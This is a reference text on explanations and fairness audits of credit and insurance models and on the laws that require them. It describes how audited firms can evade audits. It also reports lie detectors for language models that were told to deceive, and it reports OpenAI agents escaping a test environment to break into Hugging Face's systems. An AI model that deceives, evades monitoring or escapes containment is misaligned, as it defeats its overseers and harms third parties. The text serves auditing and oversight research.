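Applicants usually know less about explanation methods than developers do. For *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), researchers had a language model turn SHAP values into short stories and tested whether readers understood the decisions being explained. People who read the stories did better than people who saw the usual plots, by 50% on one question. Spending longer on a plot did not significantly improve people's answers.

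A bank that refuses a loan should therefore prefer a few clear sentences to a chart. But it also has to check the sentences against the attribution, because a language model can add a plausible but unsupported reason, which applicants cannot easily detect.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what EU data protection law requires, experts who assessed explanations also had doubts about SHAP. One called a plot "too difficult for me", and two thought such explanations might be misleading. The experts considered the explanations only partly suitable for contesting a decision. A customer might learn from them where to ask further questions, and one expert pointed out that people can contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

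A bank can test its loan refusal letters by asking readers what they learned. If a letter gives two missed payments as the reason, the bank can ask readers which payments it means, how to correct a mistaken record, and whether it has promised them a loan if they pay on time from now on. Asking only whether the letter was clear would be a poor substitute, since people can feel sure they understood a letter when they didn't.

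### Perceived and actual fairness

Explanations can change how fair a decision seems. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research in which explanations made people feel better informed, and feeling better informed was associated with rating the decision as fairer overall. Explanations also reduced the difference in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

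Explanations can also give people relevant information. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of experiments, describes a study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that an algorithm had distributed something unequally, and raised it when they showed an equal distribution.

The style of an explanation can affect how fair the same decision seems. In one of two online experiments for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), UK adults saw several styles of explanation for a single case. Explanations that compared the person with similar past cases made the decision seem less fair than those that showed which changes would have led to a different result. Deck and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may consider a favourable decision fair with almost any style of explanation.

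When an experiment changes only the explanation, the decisions stay the same, so any change in fairness ratings must come from people's perceptions. Deck and colleagues therefore separate perceived fairness from formal fairness, which researchers measure from the decisions. They also cite a warning that dishonest companies could use misleading explanations to hide unfair models.

Suppose the bank in the mortgage example rewrites its refusal letters, and applicants' average rating of its fairness rises from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5. The new letters may be clearer and more polite, but the bank still approves women at half the rate of men.

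## Audits in which the audited organisation controls the evidence

The bank that rewrote its refusal letters would control most of the evidence in an audit of its lending. Its employees know which version of the model is in use, keep the records of past decisions and run the software that produces explanations. An outside auditor may have to rely on whatever model, cases and charts they hand over. The bank wants to pass, so it has a reason to choose the evidence that makes it look best. Even honest employees may stop checking once they find a reassuring chart.

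### Explanations when interests conflict

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial uses of explanations. Developers looking for faults in their own model all want the most informative explanation available. But when an applicant claims that a bank's refusal was discriminatory, the bank has no incentive to give her an explanation that helps her case.

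The audited bank can protect itself without making anything up, because it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the background data and the model, and each choice can change the explanation. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

These choices multiply. If five equally accurate models all refuse an applicant, and the bank has three explanation methods and four sets of background data, it can produce 60 explanations of her refusal and send her whichever it likes.

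An examiner would find it hard to object to the bank's explanation, because there is no single correct explanation to compare it with. She can check that it is consistent with the model only if she can query the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for women and men on cases she chooses. If the bank also gave her its source code and training data, she could rule out a badly implemented method, but she still could not show that a different reasonable choice would have been the right one.

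This argument is convincing for claims about groups. Bordt and colleagues go further and call explanations of single decisions "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial contexts. That is too strong for counterfactuals, because an examiner can confirm a counterfactual by running the model, whatever the bank's motives. However, the bank may have left out another counterfactual that involved the applicant's sex.

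### Neutral plots and unchanged prices

A company can also produce a misleading picture of a whole model. Huang and Hooker describe a 2025 study of insurance pricing in which they and Xin modified a model that predicts insurance claims so that its partial dependence plot for the driver's age looked neutral. The predictions for real policyholders hardly changed.

The study proves that a plot can look neutral when prices are unequal, but it does not show how often insurers mislead people this way. Huang and Hooker add that these plots can mislead even when nobody intends it.

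The main proposed remedy is to examine the model's outputs for real customers, grouped by age, location, type of vehicle or any other relevant characteristic. An insurer's plot for age could be flat even though drivers under 25 pay €1,100 on average and drivers in their forties pay €600. The difference may be justified, since young drivers may have more accidents, but the plot alone would not have shown it.

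### What a finite audit certifies

An auditor who tests decisions directly can still check only some of them. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how unfair a company's decisions could become after it passes an audit. In their scenario, the auditor checks the model's decisions for up to B people from a known list and certifies the model. The company then switches to another model that makes the same decisions about those people but may treat everyone else on the list differently.

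To widen the gap between two groups' approval rates, the company would approve people it had refused in the favoured group and refuse people it had approved in the other group. Let N be the number of people whose decisions it could change in this way, and s_max the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the B people, the company can increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / s_max

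or by nothing if B is larger than N. Suppose that there are 500 people in each group and the certified model approves half of each, so that the gap is zero. The company could approve the 250 people it had refused in one group and refuse the 250 it had approved in the other, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 200 of these people, the company can still change 300 decisions. Each one widens the gap by 1/500, and the gap reaches 300/500, or 0.6. The audit therefore cannot exclude a later gap of at least 60 percentage points.

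A more representative audit does worse on this measure. If the auditor checks 100 people from each group and approval rates among them match those on the whole list, half of the 200 checks fall on people whose decisions the company had no wish to change. It can then change 400 decisions. The table shows the largest gap that remains possible in this example:

| People checked | Only people whose decisions the company would change | Balanced and representative selection |
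|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are pessimistic because they apply to a company that knows exactly which people the auditor checked, wants the widest possible gap, can produce any pattern of decisions, and faces no later checks. Real models are less flexible. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that would still match the audited answers, and the gaps they found were well below the theoretical ones. For logistic regression on data about criminal defendants, little manipulation was possible once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people.

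The same 200 answers are much more informative if the company doesn't change its model after the audit. If the auditor picked 100 people at random from each group, the measured gap would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Most of the difference between 14 points and 80 comes from the company's freedom to change its decisions after the audit. Auditors can restrict that freedom in several ways.

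### Hidden questions and known answers

A company might also give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an audit of 200 people from each of two groups, a company can lower the measured gap by one percentage point by changing just two answers.

Meta, which owns Facebook, runs a public library of its advertisements that regulators use to look for scams. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, then repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches would then show a cleaner platform than the one users saw.

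Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's questions. Applied to the bank, their method would work like this:

1. The bank and the auditor agree on a large set of applications, such as 13,500.
2. The bank runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random selection of the applications. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval prevents the bank from finding out which ones.
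4. The auditor calculates the gap in approval rates from those answers.

The bank reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit. But if it wants to hide a gap, it has to falsify answers throughout the large set, because it does not know which ones the auditor will retrieve. The cryptography adds little delay. Retrieving an answer from a one-gibibyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

More false answers are easier to catch with check cases to which the auditor already knows the genuine answers, perhaps from using the company's public service as an ordinary customer. If the company falsifies m of n answers and the auditor has k check cases, the chance of catching it is

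1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check case. Godinot and colleagues simulated companies that tried to hide half of their gap. With q = 0.8 and 50 check cases, the results included:

| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden questions | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden questions |
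|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions helped in every case, but often not enough. For the credit card data, the formula implies that a 95% chance of detection would take about 330 check cases if the questions were hidden and about 660 if they were not. Detection was hardest for the social media posts, where the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up 8% of the data. A company can hide a small gap with few false answers, especially when one group is small.

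If the large set of applications contains few self-employed people, the audit will provide little evidence about them, however well the auditor hides the questions. The company also still knows the whole set, so it could falsify answers throughout it and accept the higher risk of discovery.

### Comparison with live decisions

Lenders do not usually let strangers submit thousands of trial applications, so an auditor may have to collect past decisions from real customers. Bordt and colleagues mention that people can pool the decisions they have received. For example, 300 recent applicants could give the auditor their application forms and the bank's decision letters. The auditor would mix these applications with the others in the audit and compare the bank's new decisions with those in the letters.

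If all 300 match, the rule of three puts the rate of mismatches among similar applicants below about 1%. The applicants should come forward independently of the bank, because a bank that selects them could leave out decisions it does not want examined. Volunteers may not be typical either, since people the bank refused have more reason to take part.

A mismatch does not prove deception, because the bank may have retrained its model or corrected an error in the applicant's file since it wrote the letter. The auditor would need records of model versions and data changes to tell which explanation is right. The comparison can also show that a language assistant behaves differently in tests, even if the bank is honest.

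### Proof that the same model is in use

Cryptography can also prevent a company from switching models after the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for an insurer that wants to keep its model secret.

Before an audit, an insurer can publish a commitment, which is a code computed from its model and some random numbers. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the insurer cannot feasibly find a different model that fits it. The insurer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that the committed model reached, say, 95% accuracy on the audit cases, without revealing anything else about the model. Later, it can attach a similar proof to each decision about a customer to show that the same model produced it.

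However, the proof of accuracy covers only the audit cases. If the insurer knows these cases before it commits to a model, it can prepare a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit cases but less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same source. They reviewed nine published certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable to this problem, even though the cryptography in these methods was sound.

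The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases that are independent of the model and its training data. The auditor also needs new cases for each audit, because a company could prepare for cases it has already seen. For the same reason, the auditor can't use well-known public datasets.

With the right order and a proof for every live decision, the company cannot switch models. The 60-point and 80-point gaps in the earlier example are then no longer a concern, and the ordinary margin of error applies. But the proofs do not show that each customer's information was correct. If a data feed attaches another person's missed payments to an applicant, the bank can still prove that the certified model refused her on the basis of that record. Godinot and colleagues add that such proofs usually need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of extra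 computing.

### How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

Auditors often ask for more access to a model's internals to make up for their weak position. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much this helps compared with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors in three tasks and varied all three resources together:

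| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting substituted answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Access | Yes-or-no answers, then raw scores, then three internal layers | Yes-or-no answers, then raw scores, then three internal layers | Text of the reply, then word probabilities, then six internal layers |
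| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Computing (size of the auditing network) | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | About 1,200 to 30,000 weights |
| What mattered most | Data and computing | Access | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, the auditing network estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large network, going from the fewest queries to the most reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, but more access reduced it by only 1 to 3, probably because the fairness gap is calculated from outputs, which an auditor can already see.

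In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. With only yes-or-no answers, the auditing network could do no better than guess (AUC about 0.50), however much data or computing it had. Adding raw scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains more information about the input. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger networks rarely helped.

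The third task used replies in which language models had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Having more replies could partly make up for having no access to internal layers. An auditor with 3,000 replies and no layers reached an AUC of 0.90, while one with 100 replies and one layer reached 0.92. With 3,000 replies and one layer, the AUC was 0.98. The value of access also varied between models. The AUC from the text of the replies alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma.

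These lie detectors worked less well on kinds of lie that were not used in training. With the most data and full access, their average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on new kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. More data often made the detectors worse on new kinds of lie, and so did more access for some kinds, probably because the detectors became too specialised. An auditor who tests a lie detector only on the kind of lie used in training will therefore overestimate how well it works.

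The results suggest which resource matters for a task, but not how many queries a real audit needs. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and used artificial data, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. The fairness task assumed that the answers were genuine. A bank's auditor could estimate the gap in approval rates from outputs alone, but would still need check cases, live decisions or deeper access to find out whether the bank had altered those outputs.

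### Access and companies' objections

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, and the results on substituted answers and lies support them. The fairness results suggest that black-box access can be enough when the claim is only about outcomes. Casper and colleagues also considered wider purposes, such as finding rare failures, tracing their causes and discovering abilities that appear only after further training, none of which Goyal and colleagues tested.

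Cen and Alur, who defend black-box access as a minimum, say one advantage is that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true if the auditor queries the same system as customers. If the company sets up a separate connection for the audit, somebody has to check that it leads to the same model that customers use.

Companies reasonably object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics or extract its training data, so even black-box access carries some risk.

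Companies can reduce the risk of leaks without refusing auditors access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools remotely while the model stays on the company's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can add duties of confidentiality and rules against conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. All of these arrangements have problems. For instance, an auditor who cannot copy the model can still sometimes reconstruct it from the results of enough tests.

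Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating over all three resources together. A company that refuses access to a language model's internals might instead offer thousands of extra replies, which would be a reasonable trade for some kinds of lie detection. Those replies would be of little use to an auditor trying to detect substituted answers from yes-or-no outputs.

Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because it can give the public and regulators unjustified confidence in a system. Readers can judge how weak an audit was only if its report describes the conditions under which it was done.

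### What an audit report should disclose

In August 2026, external researchers investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that this was the only external investigation, and that three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such an investigation can still find important facts, but if it doesn't mention a problem, the investigators may not have been allowed to look for it.

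Goyal and colleagues want rules for audits to specify access, data and computing together for each purpose. They also cite a proposal for "audit cards", which would record these and other details in a standard form. A report on the bank's lending should include at least the following:

| Information | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The version of the model, and whether the bank fixed it before seeing the audit cases | A bank that saw the cases first could have prepared for them |
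| Who chose the cases, how they chose them, and how many came from each group | A bank could choose favourable cases, and a small group leaves a wide margin of error |
| Whether the bank could tell which answers the auditor would use | If it could, a few false answers may have been enough to pass |
| The access, number of queries and computing power the auditor had | Failing to find a problem means little if the auditor lacked the means to find it |
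| The method, settings and background data behind each explanation, and who chose them | Other reasonable choices could have given different reasons |
| How many answers the auditor compared with live decisions, and how many differed | The audited model may not be the one that customers face |
| Requests the bank refused, questions it excluded and passages it removed | The missing evidence might have changed the conclusion |

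With this information, the auditor can make a precise claim instead of stating that the bank's model is fair. The auditor might report that version 7 approved 71% of women and 74% of men, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the difference. The auditor drew 1,000 applications from each group at random after the bank had committed to the model, and the bank did not know which ones. All 300 answers that the auditor checked against applicants' letters matched. The bank refused to provide its training data, so the auditor could not investigate the cause of the difference.

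## What the law requires organisations to explain and test

Few laws require a highly detailed audit report. More often, the law requires a lender to give refused applicants its reasons, or a software company to test a product before selling it. An applicant may be entitled only to a letter, while a regulator can demand documents and inspect the model. The law seldom specifies a method, so the organisation usually has to decide which explanation or test will meet its duty.

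### A refused phone contract in Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by solely automated means, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that information has to include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

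A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells such assessments. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but it said that its method was a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unlikely to make the monthly payments.

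An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The city authorities in Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already told CK enough. She challenged their refusal, and the court that heard her case asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

The Court ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, however complex the calculation is. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm.

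The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. But if a bank told an applicant only that a higher income would have led to approval, she would not learn that the model also used her debts and missed payments. The bank should therefore list the data it used and the values it had for her. It could add the main reasons from a feature attribution, as long as it names the comparison group.

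The word "actually" means the explanation has to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the assessment that led to CK being refused, even if it had described a different one to her.

### Checking the explanation and protecting trade secrets

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought CK needed scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

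The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list as a general standard. CK has a separate right to see her personal data and make sure it is correct. That right helps an applicant who finds another person's missed payments in her file, but it does not let her test whether the bank's explanation matches its model.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which must weigh the interests in each case and decide how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The EU Court of Justice found that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

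A counterfactual tells an applicant what change would have reversed a decision. Disclosing one can still expose trade secrets, because an exact counterfactual can reveal a linear model's weights. A bank that refuses an applicant can reduce this risk by changing one feature at a time and rounding the change to a convenient amount, after checking that the rounded change still reverses the refusal. An authority with access to the model could also rerun the applicant's case to confirm this.

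The GDPR right applies only when a decision is solely automated, and many banks say that their models only support a loan officer. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty just by having an officer sign the decision. It may need evidence of how often officers disagree with the model, and why.

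Borrowers have a further right under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. This right applies even when the decision is not solely automated.

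### Four articles of the AI Act

The GDPR deals with personal data, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. These are either AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, or stand-alone systems for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that the Annex III group includes systems for judging people's creditworthiness.

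The Act gives most of the testing duties to the provider, but the deployer has to explain decisions to the people affected. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. These four articles matter most for explanations and tests:

| Article | Who owes what to whom | Methods that could supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its outputs, and give them instructions on its accuracy and limits | A readable model, or attributions with their settings and comparison group; error rates for relevant groups |
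| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits and overriding it | Experiments in which reviewers receive cases with planted mistakes |
| 15 | The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and tell deployers how accurate the system is | Random samples, tests with faulty inputs, deliberate attacks, and certificates where they are practical |
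| 86 | The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected | Checked counterfactuals and attributions, plus records of what the human decision-maker did |

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no figure. It mentions errors and faults as well as deliberate attacks, so a provider needs more than one kind of test. The bank's test with income errors of up to 5%, for example, provides evidence about ordinary mistakes but not about applicants who search for a description the model will approve. The provider has to choose and justify the limits, which is easier if it writes down the system, behaviour, conditions and criterion before testing.

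Article 13 does not require an interpretable model or any particular explanation method. Whatever method the provider chooses, it should test whether the software displays the information and whether loan officers can use it.

Adding a human decision-maker does not remove a system from the high-risk group. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines under which only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. If several AI systems jointly influence one decision, the draft treats them as a single system. This could affect the bank's language assistant, whose summaries go to the same officer as the credit model's scores. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people (use personal data to evaluate them). An assistant that calls applicants "high-risk" would probably not be exempt.

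### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed rules include Articles 13, 14 and 15, so in late 2026 the bank does not yet have to comply with those articles.

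Some systems may be exempt from these duties for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the new date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements.

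EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement by digital rights groups, objects that this gives providers a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline. The objection has merit, because a bank that introduced a model in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply to a competitor introducing one a month later. But the advantage might not last. Banks regularly retrain their models, and a bank that added new features or changed the type of model would struggle to argue that the design was the same. It is less clear whether retraining on newer loans counts as a significant change.

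### Whether Article 86 already has effect

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

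It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could argue that credit scoring is already listed in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had wanted to delay it. A bank could reply that no system listed there is legally high-risk until December 2027.

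The rule on existing systems favours the bank. Every system in use in late 2026 entered service before December 2027, so the Act would apply to its operator only if the design changed significantly on or after that date. The rule makes an express exception for the Act's prohibited practices, but none for Article 86. On this reading, the Article 86 right formally applies, but nobody can rely on it against a private lender until December 2027, and a lender with an unchanged model could avoid it even after that. This reading follows from the Act's wording, but a court might give more weight to the purpose of protecting applicants.

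Article 86 of the EU AI Act may make little practical difference for many loans, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and both the GDPR and the consumer credit directive entitle borrowers to explanations. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. Article 86 could matter more in hiring, where the consumer credit directive does not apply and a manager often makes the final choice.

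Article 86 would also require the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure, including what the human decision-maker did with its output. No explanation of the model can supply this information. If an officer refused an applicant partly because of a phone call, an attribution for the model's score would omit the call. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An applicant can do that only if she knows whether to dispute the score, the data or the officer's judgement.

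### Standards for robustness and bias

Technical standards could settle some of the questions that Article 15 leaves open. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU has officially listed for this purpose, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission asked two standards organisations for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, while the others, including those on robustness and bias, were still in development.

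In the meantime, organisations can use international documents such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers using mathematical proofs to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers reducing unwanted bias in models that sort cases or predict quantities. These documents can help a bank plan its tests, but following them does not create a legal presumption that it has complied with the AI Act.

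A standard cannot remove every choice. A standard on bias could require a bank to report approval rates and error rates for each group. But when groups repay at different rates, narrowing the gap in one measure can widen the gap in the other, so somebody would still have to decide which gap matters more and how large a gap is acceptable.

The law also affects which data the bank may use for these tests. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in 2026, allows providers and deployers of any AI system to use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete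 it once they have corrected the bias.

These safeguards protect applicants but can make an independent audit harder. Article 4a forbids the organisation to pass on the sensitive data or let other parties access it. Read literally, this would prevent the bank from giving an outside auditor each applicant's ethnic origin. The auditor might have to send the bank a program that calculates the gaps, then receive only the totals. Nobody can repeat the calculation after the bank deletes the data, so the bank should have the auditor check the program and the results before then.

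### New York City's hiring law

New York City has a much narrower requirement. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

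The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, they instead compare the proportion of each group that scores above the median.

These figures provide evidence about unequal outcomes, but not about whether the tool selects the best candidates or makes more mistakes about one group than another. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as 99 people out of 5,000. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and continue to use the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

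In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use automated tools, or may have decided that its tool is exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool does so.

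The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations. The figures don't give a reliable rate for all employers, because the violations were only possible ones and the 32 companies may not be typical. But the gap is strong evidence that the city's reviews missed problems. The city also relied mainly on complaints, which candidates are unlikely to make if they don't know that software rejected them.

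### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law focuses on reasons for individual refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant she can request them. These duties still apply in late 2026, with no exception for complex models.

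According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons for rejecting an applicant must be factors that the scoring system actually used, and must include every principal one. It is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. An attribution can help to identify the reasons, but the commentary accepts more than one comparison. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants.

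Suppose a lender uses a scorecard on which more points are better, and requires a total of 85:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Debts | 20 | 27 | 30 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 45 |

Missed payments are the leading reason on either comparison, because they put the applicant 18 points behind those who just passed and 28 behind the average of all applicants. The second reason is her debts when she is compared with those who just passed, since she is 7 points behind them on debts and only 2 on income. It becomes her income when she is compared with all applicants, because she is 15 points behind on income and 10 on debts. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give her different second reasons.

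Neither list shows the applicant what would have changed the decision. Her total is 60, and matching the average of all applicants on missed payments would raise it to 88, only just past the threshold. Regulation B does not require the lender to give her this information, but the Court of Justice suggested that such information could satisfy the GDPR.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant which agency supplied the report and how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. If the applicant's record includes someone else's missed payments, this information may be more useful to her than a better explanation of the model.

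### Supervision of financial institutions

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to control the risks, and they can ask for evidence that applicants never see. Under the US guidance on model risk management, revised in 2026, regulators expect banks to validate their models, including those they buy. This is guidance and not a regulation, so it doesn't give a refused applicant any right to an explanation.

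The earlier US guidance, from 2011, divided validation into assessing the model's design, monitoring the model continually, and comparing its predictions with actual results. The bank can do all three with the methods in this reference. It can inspect an interpretable model's curves to assess the design, track drift measures to monitor the model, and compare estimated with actual default rates once enough loans have been repaid or have defaulted.

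Canada has a similar rule that expressly covers AI. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers at the federal level, published its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and manage it from design to retirement. Riskier models should have more thorough controls.

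An inventory matters because a supervisor cannot ask for tests of a model that nobody has reported. The bank's language assistant is easy to overlook because it does not calculate a score. If its summaries influence loan decisions, the bank should list it in the inventory with the credit model, record who is responsible for it, and test how often it leaves out important facts.

### When the provider has the evidence

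A bank that buys a credit model may owe applicants an explanation but lack the information to give one. The provider may keep the weights, training data and test results secret. If the provider hosts the model, it may also have replaced the version used for a decision by the time the applicant asks about it.

In the Austrian case, the phone company refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain it. The duty applied to Dun & Bradstreet because it had itself processed CK's data to assess her. Article 86 of the AI Act instead places the duty to explain on the deployer, so an applicant would ask the bank for an explanation even if another company had built the model.

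Once Article 13 applies, the provider will have to give the bank instructions that help it interpret the output. Article 25 also requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider what information and technical access the provider will get. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Because that agreement is between the provider and its suppliers, the bank still has to negotiate its own access, especially while the high-risk rules are postponed.

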